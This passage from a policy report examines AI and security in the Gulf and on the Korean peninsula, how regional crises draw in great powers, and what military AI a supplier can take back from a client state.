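Within days, AWS urged its customers to leave the region, and it was still telling them to in September. This advice is awkward for governments that want their citizens' data stored at home, a policy often called cloud sovereignty. RUSI observes that Amazon's customers could recover because their data did not have to stay in one country, and that Ukraine has kept public services running through Russian attacks by similar means. But a government that moves its data abroad depends on another country to host it, and if it uses an American company, the data may be stored in a building that others regard as a target.

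Kahn wrote that Trump's 2025 tour of the Gulf had produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges. The Next Web reported that by April insurers and lenders were reassessing what such projects might cost them. It quoted an analyst who asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. The analyst exaggerated, since most estimates put the price of a Shahed at $20,000 or more, and one drone would not destroy a campus the size of Stargate. But insurers have to consider attacks by many drones, and months of lost business after a few damaging hits.

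The clearest sign of hesitation is at Stargate. In May 2025 OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi. More than a year later nobody had signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war is an obvious explanation, though large leases also stall over price, financing and export permits. Amazon says it is replacing the damaged equipment and remains committed to both countries. The Gulf still has the cheap energy and state money that drew these companies.

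The UAE is considering putting data centres underground. That would stop a Shahed drone, but underground sites take much longer to build, and their cooling equipment still has to release heat somewhere. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, has suggested missile defences for data centres in the region. Data centres would then have to compete with cities, airports and oil terminals for interceptors.

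Companies could also build elsewhere. The Next Web expects northern Europe, India and South-East Asia to benefit most if they do. Pakistan sent hundreds of drones across the border into India in May 2025, but they came down far from Mumbai and Chennai, India's main data-centre cities.

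## North and South Korea: AI under sanctions and under an alliance

Nvidia has promised South Korea 260,000 GPUs, about half as many as the finished Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi might hold. North Korea cannot legally import any, but in October 2026 its hackers stole $6.3 billion, nearly twice what the South Korean government plans to invest in its most ambitious AI model.

South Korea's government spends its AI money mainly on general-purpose models that it hopes to bring close to the frontier, and neither Korean government is known to be pursuing superintelligence. The danger specific to the peninsula comes from military AI. South Korea plans to destroy the North's missiles before launch if an attack looks imminent. Software that finds launchers faster could tempt Seoul to act on that plan and increase Pyongyang's fear of it.

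### A contest for a national model

South Korea's science ministry launched a competition in June 2025 to develop Korean foundation models, large general-purpose models that other developers can adapt. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the ministry wanted these models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It eliminated two of the five original teams in January 2026, admitted the startup Motif Technologies to fill a vacant place, and eliminated Motif in August. It expects to choose two finalists from the remaining three teams in February 2027.

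The table gives the August scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, as reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

| Team | Model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

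The ministry dropped Motif's model, which had the best benchmark score, ranking tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) explains that benchmarks counted for only 40 points out of 100. Experts and users awarded the rest, and officials judged Motif's model less usable than the others. Motif has objected. The ministry's choice suits a programme meant to spread AI through Korean industry much better than one meant to catch up with OpenAI.

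The models are large. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in the previous version, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*. That is more than six times the size of the current model from India's Sarvam. One of the heads of LG's laboratory said it was hard to narrow the gap with big foreign companies using small models alone.

### Ten times the chips

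By the autumn the government had decided that the competition would not produce a frontier model. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that global competition had entered a different phase in April, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. The government therefore plans to start a separate frontier project in March 2027. It would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Each team in the older competition gets about 1,000 GPUs.

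Private companies would have to add their own money. An opposition lawmaker put the total at 16 trillion won, 11 trillion of it private, and asked why the ministry had so little paperwork for a project of this size (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). Parliament passed the 2027 budget anyway on 2 December, giving the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, about 85% more than in 2026 (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*).

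A US–China treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would severely restrict this programme. If 1,000 of the B200 chips used in the competition ran at 40% of their peak speed, or about 9 × 10^14 operations a second each, they would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 13 days. Rules written by two other governments would force Seoul to give up the frontier project, and probably to stop training new large models in the older competition too.

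South Korea gets most of its AI chips through an October 2025 deal with Nvidia. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the government each expect 50,000 GPUs, and Naver's cloud company expects 60,000, so only about a fifth of the total is for the state. By November 2026 the government had secured the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s and expected the rest by early 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*).

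Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Elon Musk said that many of Huang's deals had been handshake agreements and that some would now be lost. Nvidia assured the ministry that it would still deliver, and CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026) reports that 10,000 government-funded GPUs were already in use. The government's share looks fairly safe, but the companies' shares are harder to judge without seeing the contracts.

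### Which rival do officials have in mind?

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that the older of the two model programmes should spread AI through industry and the public sector. He justified the frontier project as necessary to solve problems "facing humanity" and respond to cyber threats, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). He has also warned that countries without frontier AI could fall much further behind those that have it.

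Ryu was more openly strategic. In an interview printed in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), he called the future model an asset for national security but did not mention North Korea. He thought that matching American companies was unrealistic, but that a model as good as China's best was a reasonable goal.

Independence from foreign suppliers probably matters more to South Korea than officials' talk of humanity suggests. The competition's rules rewarded models trained from scratch, and Naver's team was eliminated in January after a dispute over its use of a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. But a "sovereign" Korean model still runs on American chips, and in November Nvidia bought 4.13% of Naver.

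The cybersecurity argument does involve North Korea, which South Korean investigators have often blamed for attacks on banks, government offices and cryptocurrency exchanges. The ministry is training one of its Korean models on security data and wants it ready by the end of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end*. Such a model would be useful against hackers from North Korea or anywhere else. On the public evidence, North Korea is at most a minor reason why South Korea is building general-purpose AI.

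### An army with fewer soldiers

It matters far more to the armed forces, but they also want AI because they are running short of soldiers. South Korea has one of the world's lowest birth rates, and its military shrank by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000 troops in 2025, while the North has more than a million. Cameras that can tell a person from a deer would let the army guard the border with fewer conscripts.

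South Korea's defence ministry opened an AI centre in 2024 at the Agency for Defense Development, the state's weapons laboratory. Korean Air is developing a drone to fly alongside crewed fighters. The new budget pays for "physical AI" models, which control robots and other machines, for use in both factories and defence. These models link the civilian and military programmes directly, but on a small scale. The three large projects that include them share 800 billion won, about a sixth of what the government is spending on the top-tier language model.

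Little public information exists about how well the military systems work. Nobody has used them in a war, so there is no combat record, not even a disputed one like India's or Israel's.

### Research and drones in the North

North Korea has had an AI research institute since 2013. Hyuk Kim, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, reviewed the country's published research for the website 38 North in 2024. He found work on nuclear reactor safety and on a war-game simulation that used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Some North Korean researchers had worked with colleagues in China. The published papers are evidence that the country has competent people, but they don't show what its military laboratories can build.

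Kim Jong Un has promoted AI mainly for use in drones. In March 2025 he watched a test of attack drones that state media described as equipped with AI, and he has called the technology a priority several times since. On 29 October 2026 he attended the opening of an exhibition of multipurpose and attack drones and demanded "absolute superiority" in the field, according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader attends drone technology exhibition* (2026). Sputnik's *朝中社：金正恩呼吁加速发展人工智能无人武器装备* (2026), citing North Korean state media, reports that he also called for faster work on building AI into uncrewed weapons. The event also included the first public firing of a 600 mm rocket launcher named "Sniper".

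All of these reports go back to the North Korean state news agency. A photograph of a drone hitting a truck cannot show whether software recognised the truck, a pilot steered the drone by video, or someone typed in the coordinates beforehand. Iran made similar claims before its war, and investigators later found little to support them. North Korea could be further along than Iran was, because Russia may be sharing what it has learned in Ukraine, but no outsider has examined one of these drones.

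### Foreign chatbots and fake employees

North Korea's use of AI in fraud is better documented, because much of the fraud happens on American companies' computers. Thousands of North Korean programmers work abroad, mostly in China and Russia, and take remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. Most of their wages go to the state.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some North Korean IT workers had used Claude to write applications, pass technical interviews and then do the work. Several seemed unable to write code or professional English without it. With AI, the state no longer has to spend years training each worker before sending them to a foreign employer. A month later the South Korean security company Genians described hackers who had used ChatGPT to make a fake South Korean military identity card for a phishing email.

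Sanctions do little to limit this use of AI, which requires only a laptop, an internet connection and someone else's name. Developers can ban the accounts they detect, but North Korean users can open new ones or download an open-weight model.

### What $6.3 billion could buy

The Binance theft best shows how much money this kind of work can bring in. On or about 29 October, the day Kim's drone exhibition opened, hackers took more than $6 billion in virtual assets from the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. At current exchange rates, the hackers took the equivalent of roughly a fifth of the North's entire national income in 2024, which the Bank of Korea estimated at about 44 trillion won.

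According to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, blames North Korea for almost 90% of the money lost to cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 and for more than $13 billion of losses since 2021. The Binance theft accounts for nearly half of that sum.

AI had a modest part in the operation. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigators had found months of preparation, with sham job interviews and the hijacking of a Binance AI tool. The thieves then laundered the money through about 12,000 wallets, moving it to a new one every 25 seconds. But a founder of the tracing company Elliptic thought this was ordinary automation supervised by people, not an AI agent.

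Pyongyang will receive far less than the full amount. Investigators quickly froze about $3 billion. A researcher quoted by Greig says that TraderTraitor typically passes stolen funds straight to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so the launderers may bear some of the loss from the freeze. The size of the launderers' cut is unknown.

Suppose North Korea gets about $1.65 billion, half of what was not frozen. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would pay for more than 50,000 of them, four times as many as India obtained in its first round. But North Korea cannot buy them legally, because a 2017 UN resolution bans exports of machinery and electrical equipment to the country, including computers and chips. Smugglers might bring a few hundred GPUs across the Chinese border, but tens of thousands would be hard to hide from sellers and, once installed, from satellites.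 North Korea is also short of electricity and of people who have run such a cluster. Renting computers abroad under false names would be easier, and its IT workers already know how to use false identities.

There is no public evidence that North Korea has done any of this on a large scale, or spent stolen money on AI at all. American officials say the proceeds pay for nuclear weapons and missiles, which are the obvious priority. Sanctions monitoring has also weakened since Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert panel in 2024. North Korea is very unlikely to train a frontier model at home, but monitors could easily miss a few smuggled servers running a downloaded model.

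### What the alliance changes

South Korea gets its best chips because it is an American ally. It was one of the 18 allies exempt from the Biden administration's proposed caps on chip exports. It is also a supplier, since SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Washington could still pressure Seoul by withholding GPUs, but it would be threatening one of its own suppliers.

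The alliance also affects what Seoul wants military AI for. In return for the American nuclear guarantee, known as extended deterrence, South Korea has repeatedly agreed not to build its own nuclear weapons. To counter the North's nuclear weapons, it instead spends heavily on conventional missiles, surveillance satellites and missile defence, all of which can use AI.

In a war, an American general would command most South Korean forces as well as the American ones. Seoul has wanted to take over that command for years. Washington's conditions include the ability to counter the North's missiles, so better surveillance would help the South take command as well as defend itself. Shared command also pushes the South towards software that works with American systems. But the South Korean military set up its own Strategic Command in 2024 to control its most powerful missiles, and it could conceivably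 use them before the allies had agreed on what was happening.

### Thirty minutes to strike first

South Korea calls its plan for pre-emptive strikes the Kill Chain. When the military described it in the early 2010s, it gave each step a time limit:

1. Detect a missile launcher preparing to fire: one minute.
2. Identify it: one minute.
3. Decide whether to attack: three minutes.
4. Hit it: 25 minutes.

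The North has since built many solid-fuel missiles, which crews do not have to fuel before launch and can fire within minutes of leaving a tunnel, so thirty minutes may now be too slow. Even if AI made detection and identification instant, it would save only two minutes. AI would help more beforehand, by tracking launchers from day to day so that the South knows where to look. South Korea completed a set of five military satellites in November 2025, four of them with radar that works through cloud and at night. Software can compare their images much faster than analysts can.

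A cautious South Korean president would not risk Seoul on an attempt to disarm the North, even with accurate AI-assisted targeting. If the North had 30 nuclear-armed launchers and the South had a 95% chance of finding and destroying each, the chance of destroying all 30 would be 0.95^30, or about 21%. On average, one or two would survive. At 80%, an average of six would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in a thousand. This calculation treats each launcher as independent, but one good decoy design might fool the software every time.

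North Korea has to worry about a South Korean president who would strike first, and it has few satellites or radars to show it what the South is doing. In response, it passed a law in September 2022 that provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance, if an attack endangers the command and control of its nuclear forces. The law also allows nuclear use when the leadership judges that an attack on it is close.

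South Korea's plans threaten that leadership. Alongside the Kill Chain, it has missile defences and a plan for massive retaliation, which would target the command in Pyongyang after a nuclear attack. When a strike begins, the North might not be able to tell whether it is limited to launchers or is the start of a campaign to kill Kim Jong Un. Each government has therefore announced that it may shoot first if it believes the other is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, which can lead to a war that neither side wants.

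"Automatically" could refer to standing orders that let surviving officers fire, or to a machine like the Soviet "dead hand". North Korean media have since mentioned a nuclear command system called the "nuclear trigger" without explaining how it works. There is no evidence that it uses AI. The law may also be partly a bluff, but South Korean planners can hardly test whether it is.

### Could better warning calm a crisis?

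The counterargument is that the South is more likely to strike by mistake when its surveillance is poor. If satellites show the North's launchers in their usual places, a president can wait. Better software should also raise fewer false alarms.

A hypothetical example shows both the strength of this argument and a difficulty with it. Suppose the North is preparing to attack on one tense day in 1,000, and a system catches 95% of real preparations but gives a false alarm on 2% of the other days. Over 1,000 tense days, there would be about 20 false alarms and one real one, so each alarm would have about a 4.5% chance of being real. If AI cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, there would be only about one false alarm over the same period, and the chance that an alarm is real would rise to about 49%.

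The better system is safer if the president treats alarms the same way as before. But a president who has learned to ignore the first system might act on the second, and would still be wrong half the time. With three minutes to decide, the president would have little chance to check. Better warning therefore makes a crisis calmer if Seoul uses it to gain time, but more dangerous if Seoul uses it to justify a faster strike.

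Surveillance also reassures only the side that has it. North Korea cannot see the images that persuaded Seoul to hold back, and it knows that the same images would guide an attack. The peninsula might be safer if the North could see better too. The early-warning aircraft that Kim inspected in 2025 might help if it spared his officers from guessing. Hotlines would be a cheaper way to reassure him, but the North stopped answering them in 2023 and renounced what was left of the 2018 inter-Korean military agreement the same year.

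### Do the two Koreas race each other?

North and South Korea do not compete with each other in general-purpose AI. South Korean officials compare their models with Chinese and American ones, and the government would still want its 10,000 Vera Rubin chips if North Korea disarmed.

AI is becoming part of the arms race between the two Koreas, but there is no good evidence that either government buys military AI because the other has it. The South's satellites and Kill Chain exist because of the North's missiles, and the North's mobile launchers and its 2022 law are in part a response to the threat of a first strike. Kim, however, justified his drone programme by pointing to changes in modern warfare, which his soldiers had experienced while fighting for Russia against Ukraine. South Korea's military would need machines to make up for its shortage of conscripts even if the North had no drones.

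A US–China limit on frontier training would therefore apply almost entirely to the South, and it would restrict the wrong programme. It could stop South Korea from developing a language model without changing either side's plans to strike first.

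## How regional crises draw in the great powers

If South Korea fired at North Korean launchers on its own judgement, the United States could be at war within an hour, whether or not the White House wanted it. This is an example of catalytic escalation, in which a regional state's crisis pulls a great power into the conflict, by design or by accident.

Regional crises can draw in the great powers in three ways. A client state can deliberately alarm its patron, usually by hinting at nuclear use, to make it step in. A patron can step in without any such hint, to protect its own bases, oil supplies or reputation. Or a third party can deceive the great powers, for instance by staging an attack that each blames on the other. Cold War strategists worried about this last possibility, which they called catalytic war.

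It is hard to tell afterwards whether a patron acted because of its client's signal or out of self-interest. A patron that responds to a signal nearly always has its own reasons to act, and both governments may have a motive to misrepresent what happened.

### Bombs meant to alarm an ally

In a 2014 book on regional nuclear powers, the political scientist Vipin Narang developed a theory based on the client's signal to its patron. McAllister, Coe and colleagues (2015) review the book at length in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17*. Narang sorts nuclear postures by what the weapons are for. Under assured retaliation, a state threatens to answer a nuclear attack in kind, as India does. Under asymmetric escalation, it threatens to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional invasion, as Pakistan does now. Under a catalytic posture, it threatens to bring out its weapons in a desperate moment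 so that a patron, typically the United States, will intervene. Arms Control Wonk (2015) lists South Africa, Israel and Pakistan as the states that began with a catalytic posture.

The plan works only if the patron notices the preparations, believes them, and decides that sending arms or restraining the enemy is better than staying out of the crisis.

Narang found that the posture did little to deter attacks. Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers, thinks this is the wrong test because the posture is meant to bring in the patron, so he counts the American resupply of Israel in 1973 as a success. Alexandre Debs, another reviewer, points out that the posture is cheap because it doesn't require a large arsenal that can survive an attack. Both defences assume that the nuclear signal led the patron to help.

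South Africa is the weakest case. It built six bombs, mostly in the 1980s, and planned to reveal them to Western governments if Soviet-backed forces threatened it. It never carried out the plan and had dismantled the bombs by 1991. Narang allowed that the chance of an American rescue may have been only slightly above zero. Andrew Coe objects in the roundtable that if such a small chance counts as having a patron, China, France and India had one too.

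### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and within a day some Israeli leaders feared for the country's survival. In 1991 the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that Israeli ministers had armed nuclear missiles and aircraft on 8 October and had told the US government in order to blackmail it into an emergency airlift of weapons.

For *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973* (2013), Colby, Cohen and colleagues spent almost a year checking this story in American archives and with surviving officials. They concluded that Israel probably readied some of its nuclear forces in the first days, as a precaution rather than as a message. American intelligence very likely noticed, but this had no significant effect on American decisions. Around 7 October, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan probably proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir turned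 him down.

William Quandt, who handled the Middle East on the US National Security Council staff, was the main witness cited for the alert. He remembered learning that Israel had put its Jericho missiles on alert. He doubted that Israel ever made an explicit threat and thought it did not need to, because everyone knew what a desperate Israel might do. But he attributed the 13 October decision to mount a full airlift mainly to Soviet supply flights and a failed ceasefire effort.

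In *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, Raz (2014) doubts that there was any alert in those first days. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, said nobody had told him of one, and no document recording one has been found. Raz thinks Quandt probably confused it with a later event. On or about 17 October, Israel deployed a Jericho battery without camouflage in response to Soviet Scud missiles in Egypt, expecting Soviet satellites to spot it. If Raz is right, the one clear signal came four days after Washington had decided on the airlift, and Israel meant it for Cairo. The archives therefore give little support to Montgomery's view that Israel got its weapons through a nuclear signal. Quandt's unspoken fear may still have mattered, but it would have existed whatever Israel did with its missiles that week.

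The United States acted largely out of self-interest in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. It did not want Soviet arms to decide the outcome, and on 24 October it put its nuclear forces on worldwide alert after Moscow threatened to send troops to Egypt. According to Foreign Policy (2019), a bad sensor reading contributed to the alert. American forces had detected what looked like radiation from a Soviet freighter, and officials concluded, almost certainly wrongly, that Moscow was sending nuclear warheads to Egypt.

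### Pakistan's signals to Washington

In the spring of 1990 an uprising in Kashmir brought India and Pakistan close to war. President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to Islamabad on 20 May and then to New Delhi. The crisis eased two weeks after his return, according to Varadarajan (2006).

Hersh later reported that Pakistan had been on the verge of deploying nuclear weapons and that Gates had defused the most dangerous nuclear confrontation since 1945. Gates confirmed in the Los Angeles Times article *1990 India-Pakistan Nuclear Showdown Detailed in Magazine* that he had made the trip. Senior South Asian and American officials have denied Hersh's account, and scholars such as Devin Hagerty dispute it. Even if Hersh was wrong, Washington would have had good reason to send Gates, since a conventional war between two states able to build nuclear weapons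 was frightening enough.

In October 1990 the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan because of its nuclear programme, so Pakistan could no longer count on an American rescue. Narang (2009), in *Posturing for Peace?*, dates Pakistan's change to asymmetric escalation, the threat to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack, to 1998, the year of its nuclear tests.

Pakistan kept signalling to Washington even after its nuclear posture changed. In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) rank the international community, principally the United States, as the main audience for Pakistan's messages during the 2001–02 standoff, followed by India and then Pakistan's own people. Moeed Yusuf later became Pakistan's national security adviser, so he knows how its officials think and has some interest in presenting them as prudent. In late May 2002 Pakistan tested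 three nuclear-capable missiles in four days. It also applied pressure without nuclear weapons by reminding Washington that troops facing India could not help with the war in Afghanistan.

Sood (2026) gives a surprisingly similar Indian view in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*. He thinks Pakistan manipulates nuclear fear to draw in outsiders, hoping that the United States will restrain India and China will lend political support.

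India has done something similar. In the 2019 crisis, after Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, officials from both countries told the Americans that the other side was preparing its nuclear forces. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, wrote that it took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not doing so. Sood suspects some exaggeration but calls the American intervention critical. Of these cases, 2019 has the best evidence that nuclear alarm brought Washington in, though only as a mediator.

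### Who stopped the fighting in May 2025?

The fighting in May 2025 was much heavier than in 2019, yet Sood writes that nuclear signalling was almost absent, and Yusuf and Zeb agree. The closest thing to a signal was the reported meeting of Pakistan's nuclear command body. Vice President JD Vance telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, on the evening of 9 May, before India hit the Nur Khan air base and before Pakistan's military announced the meeting, so the announcement cannot have prompted his call. Washington may have learned of the planned meeting earlier, since Sood writes that reports of a meeting helped to change its assessment.

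The change was abrupt, as Vance had called the conflict none of America's business only a day or so earlier. On 8 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already urged both sides to calm down, according to ISAS's *The United States Role in the Recent India Pakistan Crisis*. But Vance did not call Modi until nearly three days after India's first strikes, and the ceasefire came within a day of that call.

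Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before India or Pakistan did. The State Department then called it "U.S.-brokered", which South Asian Voices (2025) described as concerning because it contradicted India's official position that the two armies arranged the ceasefire between themselves. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said in an interview reported by Dawn that Vance had warned of a large Pakistani attack, that Modi was unmoved, and that nobody had linked trade to a ceasefire. He also said that Rubio told him the next morning that Pakistan was ready to talk. Most people would call that mediation, so his account supports only the narrower claim that American pressure did not change India's mind.

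The Wire sensibly reconciles the competing accounts by saying that the two armies settled the details without outside help, but were talking because Washington had pushed both governments towards a truce. How long the fighting would have lasted without that pressure is less clear. India could argue that its strikes on air bases had made Pakistan ready to stop. Yusuf and Zeb think that India sought American help once Pakistan began hitting back, and stopped before it felt it had achieved its aims. Each country's account suits its politics, since India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir and Pakistan has long wanted it. American diplomacy probably shortened the conflict, but Trump's repeated claim that it prevented a nuclear war is much less certain.

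The prospect of mediation can also make a crisis more likely. Yusuf and Zeb argue that after Washington accepted India's cross-border raid in 2016, Indian leaders may have felt freer to use limited force and rely on the Americans to restrain Pakistan. If so, a dependable mediator can encourage limited conflict by making a larger war seem less likely, somewhat as nuclear weapons do according to the stability–instability paradox.

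### Did Israel draw the United States into war with Iran?

The order of events in June 2025 suggests that Israel drew the United States into its conflict with Iran. Israel attacked first, when American negotiators were about to hold another round of talks with Tehran, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the attack unilateral. Nine days later, American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Israel could not have completed its campaign without the United States because one of those sites, Fordow, was too deep underground for Israeli bombs.

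But Washington had its own reasons to fight, since American presidents of both parties had spent two decades trying to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The United States bombed the sites it had always cared about, and a ceasefire took effect two days later. Washington decided how far to go, though Israel probably determined the timing.

In February 2026 the two countries attacked on the same day, so the United States was not joining a war already under way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach?* notes that the Trump administration gave Iran's nuclear programme as an initial reason for the war, after repeated negotiations had failed. This is weak evidence that the United States acted on its own motives, though, because a government persuaded into war by an ally would also give reasons of its own.

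Rubio gave the best evidence that Israel forced the US decision to strike Iran. Two days into the war, he told reporters that the administration had known Israel was going to act, had expected Iran to retaliate against American forces, and had struck first to limit casualties. Trump contradicted him the next day, saying that he might have forced Israel's hand. Trump's denial is also weak evidence, because presidents don't want to look led by an ally.

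Rubio's explanation could account for the date of the attack but not its aims, because protecting American bases did not require regime change. It also does not explain why Washington, which supplies many of Israel's weapons, could not have insisted on a delay. The United States later negotiated its own terms with Tehran, too. On balance, it seems that the United States was pursuing aims it shared with its client, Israel, and that Israel had a good deal of influence over the timing. Israel is not known to have sent a nuclear signal in either war.

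### Pakistan as go-between

Pakistan was carrying messages between Washington and Tehran in June 2026, thirteen months after American officials had done the same between Islamabad and New Delhi. On 12 June its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, said the two sides had agreed on a final text, which neither had confirmed. Trump had said he was not "100 percent" certain of a deal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and RFE/RL's *Deal Or No Deal?* described a nervous wait the next day. Sharif was roughly right, since the memorandum followed two days later.

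Pakistan borders Iran and depends on oil from the Gulf, so it had reason to want the war to end. It had also stayed on good terms with Trump, whom Sharif had publicly thanked for the 2025 ceasefire. But it could not punish either side when the truce broke down. In South Asia, by contrast, the United States could offer both rivals something or withhold it. Pakistan's mediation shows that a regional state, even one armed by China, can help a great power seek an end to a war, provided both sides want to stop.

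### What AI could change

There are four arguments that AI will make it easier for a regional crisis to pull in a great power. They concern military AI and widely available tools for making fakes, and would apply even if nobody built superintelligence.

Faster targeting and air defence could leave a patron too little time to restrain its client, though this is still untested. In 2025 Washington took nearly three days to intervene at the highest level, whereas South Korea's plan for striking the North's missiles once allowed three minutes to decide. If automated forces could do four days' damage in an hour, the chance to stop them would pass while American officials were still reading the first reports.

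However, even without AI, clients keep plans from their patrons when they expect a refusal. Yusuf and Zeb write that India did not tell Washington before its 2016 raid, and that Pakistan did not tell Washington before retaliating in 2019. Better surveillance might even help a patron notice a client's preparations earlier.

Forged evidence has already appeared in crises, but no great power is known to have entered one because of an AI fake. Hoaxes caused trouble even before AI could copy a particular person's voice. During the Mumbai attacks of 2008, someone pretending to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert, and the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, had to track down the real minister to find out whether he had made the threat.

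The Stimson Center found "unprecedented levels of mis- and disinformation" in the May 2025 crisis, and one reported fake was synthetic audio of a Pakistani nuclear alert. There is no sign that it influenced Washington, which can check such claims against satellite images and intercepted communications. A forgery would be most dangerous if it confirmed what a government already feared and the government had no time to check it. The false radiation reading in 1973 had much the same effect, though nobody forged it.

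Sharing data and targeting systems can also draw a great power into a regional crisis, and states already share them. If a patron's satellite finds a target and its software guides the missile there, the victim has reason to treat the patron as a participant, even if the patron's leaders knew nothing about that particular strike. Iran used a satellite bought from a Chinese company to target American bases. India says that China gave Pakistan live intelligence in May 2025, though it has not proved this. Neither the United States nor India attacked China, so this kind of escalation is still hypothetical. A live feed would create a more serious problem than a satellite sold before the war, because the patron would have to decide every day whether to keep providing it.

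Attacks on a patron's compute abroad have happened too. Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, but the United States was already fighting Iran, so the attacks drew nobody new into the war. There has been no test of how the United States or China would respond if it were at peace and a missile in some other regional war destroyed an AI campus belonging to one of its companies. Governments often tolerate damage to company property abroad, and either government might do so here, but this would be less likely if its citizens had died or the campus had been training a frontier model.

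### Would a regional war end US–China talks?

Barnett argues that a direct war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible, and could push both countries to build more advanced AI in the hope of a decisive military advantage. A regional crisis could cause such a war but usually would not.

The US–China talks survived the Iran war, which is a milder test. Trump postponed a visit to Beijing from the end of March to May because of the war. The year's summits and the agreement on an AI dialogue still went ahead, although the United States was intermittently bombing a country that had sold most of its oil to China. This is only partly reassuring, because China stayed out of the fighting. It might find that harder in Korea, where it has a defence treaty with the North and the United States has one with the South. If Chinese targeting data helped to kill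 American soldiers there, the two governments would probably suspend talks on AI risks.

The 1973 Arab-Israeli war brought the superpowers closer to conflict but also led them to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union flew weapons to opposite sides, then jointly sponsored a UN ceasefire resolution on 22 October. Two days later, the United States put its nuclear forces on alert. Talks on limiting nuclear weapons still continued, and in November 1974 the two governments agreed in outline to equal limits on missiles and bombers. But the war also gave American opponents of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, a strong argument against trusting the Soviet Union.

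China and the United States also both tried to calm the 2001–02 standoff between India and Pakistan. Beijing advised Pakistan to show restraint and supported American efforts, according to Yusuf and Zeb. They think China would make a poor mediator now, because India saw how much Chinese weapons helped Pakistan in 2025. But China would not have to be neutral to restrain Pakistan while Washington pressed India to show restraint.

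The AI incident channel could be useful in such a crisis, for instance to check whether a recording was fake. Both sides would need some willingness to reveal what their intelligence services knew, and officials with the authority to answer in the middle of the night.

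## Military AI supplied by the United States, China and Russia

A patron can press its client to stop fighting by threatening to withhold the weapons and software the client is using. Some military AI runs on the supplier's own computers, so the supplier can switch it off within a day. Other kinds no longer depend on the supplier once they are delivered. The known transfers to regional states involve military AI already in use, and none is known to include the parameters of an unreleased frontier model or help with developing superintelligence.

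### What a supplier can take back

The speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| What the patron supplies | How fast it can end the supply | What the client keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service or hosted model | Hours to days | Data it has copied elsewhere |
| Live intelligence and satellite images | At once | Old images and target lists |
| Weapons with built-in autonomy | Months or years, as spare parts and updates run out | Everything already delivered |
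| Chips | Future sales only | Working hardware for several years |
| Copied model weights | Never | The whole model |
| Training, designs and know-how | Never | All of it, plus any improvements |

The same language model can belong in the first row or the fifth, depending on whether the client has the weights. The supplier can close the client's account if the model stays on the supplier's servers, but a client with the weights can run the model without the supplier. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under two hours.

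A supplier can easily withhold intelligence, but some of what it has already shared stays useful longer than the rest. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. An attacker can still use a week-old image of a bridge, but probably not one of a mobile missile launcher.

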